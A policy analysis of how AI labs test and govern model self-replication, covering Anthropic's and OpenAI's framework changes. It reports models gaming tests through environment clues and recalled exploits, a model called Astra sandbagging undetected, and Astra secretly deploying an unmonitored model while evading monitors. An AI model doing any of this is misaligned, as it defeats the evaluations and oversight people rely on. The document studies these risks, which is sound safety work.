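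Besides faking packages, models can raise their scores by using clues in the test environment or material recalled from training. In one biology test, OpenAI found that early versions of a model had used the name of a setting to work out how many answers were correct. On ExploitBench, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from training. Setup benchmarks built from public repositories can have the same problem, because a model may have read a project's Dockerfile during training. It would be much less likely to recall a solution for an unusual combination of driver, processor and inference server.

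Evaluators can guard against false success in a replication test fairly easily by shutting down the original model and asking the copy several new questions. A server that returns prepared answers should fail this check, and so should one that forwards requests to the original.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect. When researchers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. This shows that the model can hide its ability, but not that it would choose to. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators can respond to sandbagging by finding a way to bring out the model's real ability or by assuming a cautious upper estimate of it.

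A setup score could help detect sandbagging, because a setup test looks like everyday work and gives a model less reason to underperform deliberately. Suppose a model starts inference servers in 90% of ordinary tasks but in only 10% of replication tests on similar machines, with access already provided. The evaluator should find out why. The cause may be a refusal that the grader missed, a poor harness or sandbagging. If the model did equally badly on both tests, the comparison would not show whether it was sandbagging.

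### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary set of rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic downgraded replication in version 2.0 (October 2024), the change Air and colleagues describe, and removed it in version 3.0 (February 2026).

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical essay, supports the claim about version 2.0. It says the policy mentioned replication only in brackets, as something that may warrant attention, and did not mention a model stealing its own weights. It also objects that the original policy aimed to contain the model, while the new one aimed only to protect the weights from theft. The objection is reasonable because security against outside thieves may not stop an agent that already works inside the company.

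The claim about version 3.0 is based on Air and colleagues' own reading of the policy. Anthropic's public summary of changes to the policy, which goes up to version 3.3 in May 2026, doesn't mention replication and so gives no reason for removing it. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said more generally that it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary and make its decisions more transparent.

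Anthropic had already used an indirect test of autonomy. It set a warning line at 50% success on five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, and counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commenter points out that these tasks did not define the replication threshold, and suggests that the warning test may have been a bad one. Using a setup score in place of a replication test would be open to the same criticism until someone compared the two directly.

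Anthropic has since moved towards judging overall risk. In February 2026 it said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 introduced regular reports covering all its released models. A setup score could be one piece of evidence in such a report. Anthropic has also continued to research replication, and Zhou and Freeman's study came out eight months after version 3.0.

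### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's framework confirms what Air and colleagues say about replication. The first version tracked Model Autonomy, a category that included both replication and self-improvement. Version 2, from April 2025, tracks only self-improvement, hacking, and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI measures these capabilities before major releases and requires safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. Replication is now a research category, which OpenAI only studies but may track later.

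Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described the same revision as adding a category for models that could self-replicate. That is also true, since replication previously had no category of its own, but the change in status matters more.

OpenAI's reason is that its threat model for replication was not yet mature enough. To be tracked, a risk has to meet five conditions:

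- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure it.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm would not have been possible with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI doesn't specify which of these conditions replication fails to meet. Measuring replication was a fair concern in 2025, when most tests covered only parts of the process, but Palisade's experiment weakened that concern. The link to severe harm is less clear, because a copied model might only use up someone's computing power.

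The category is also narrow, covering only replication that causes severe harm without using any capability OpenAI tracks elsewhere. Palisade's agents broke into their targets, so a more dangerous version of that experiment would probably fall under hacking. But the lower of the two hacking thresholds requires either attacks on reasonably well-defended systems or the automated discovery of important flaws. It isn't obvious where OpenAI would place a model that spread only through devices with no login, like those in Zhou and Freeman's test.

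Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI should track replication at the top level. He thinks defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is "doomed", especially for autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is milder and calls the research categories good, but raises the concern that a model might undermine its safeguards without anyone noticing.

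Mowshowitz's objection is a strong argument for continuing to test replication, since unexpected routes to harm are quite likely. It is a weaker argument for a fixed threshold, because OpenAI would still have to decide which results should trigger which safeguards. METR had published its rogue replication threat model five months before version 2 came out, so OpenAI had at least a detailed starting point.

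OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, brings back part of the idea. It divides loss of control into three tiers. One example for the highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while others are trying to stop it. Apart from self-improvement, these tiers are exploratory and may change substantially.

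According to the same document, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but passing them doesn't prove that it has. This applies well to setup tests. They could help rule out a dangerous level in small models that still fail simple installations, but they can't rule out much for the leading models, most of which now do well on such tests.

OpenAI's recent testing includes tasks closer to a rogue deployment. For the Astra system card, researchers rebuilt parts of the company's infrastructure in isolation and told the model to carry out secret side tasks, such as moving protected weights or deploying an unapproved version of a model. In one run with step-by-step instructions, Astra got a model answering requests without monitoring, and a specialised monitor with access to the full record missed it. Overall, Astra evaded that kind of monitor at a rate close to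 zero. The test is better evidence about rogue deployment inside a developer than an ordinary setup score, because it measures both the technical work and whether anyone notices.

The system card also includes a result similar to a setup score, though OpenAI uses it to judge biological risk. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested whether agents could reproduce biological AI models from published papers, which involves getting research software to work. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance on average, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

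In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the chief scientist attributed the lack of monitoring to the company's underestimating what the model could do. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now monitors all training and testing that involves tools. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This monitoring rule requires only a rough ranking of models, so a misleading score on setup or replication would do less harm than under a policy that applies only after a model passes a particular test.
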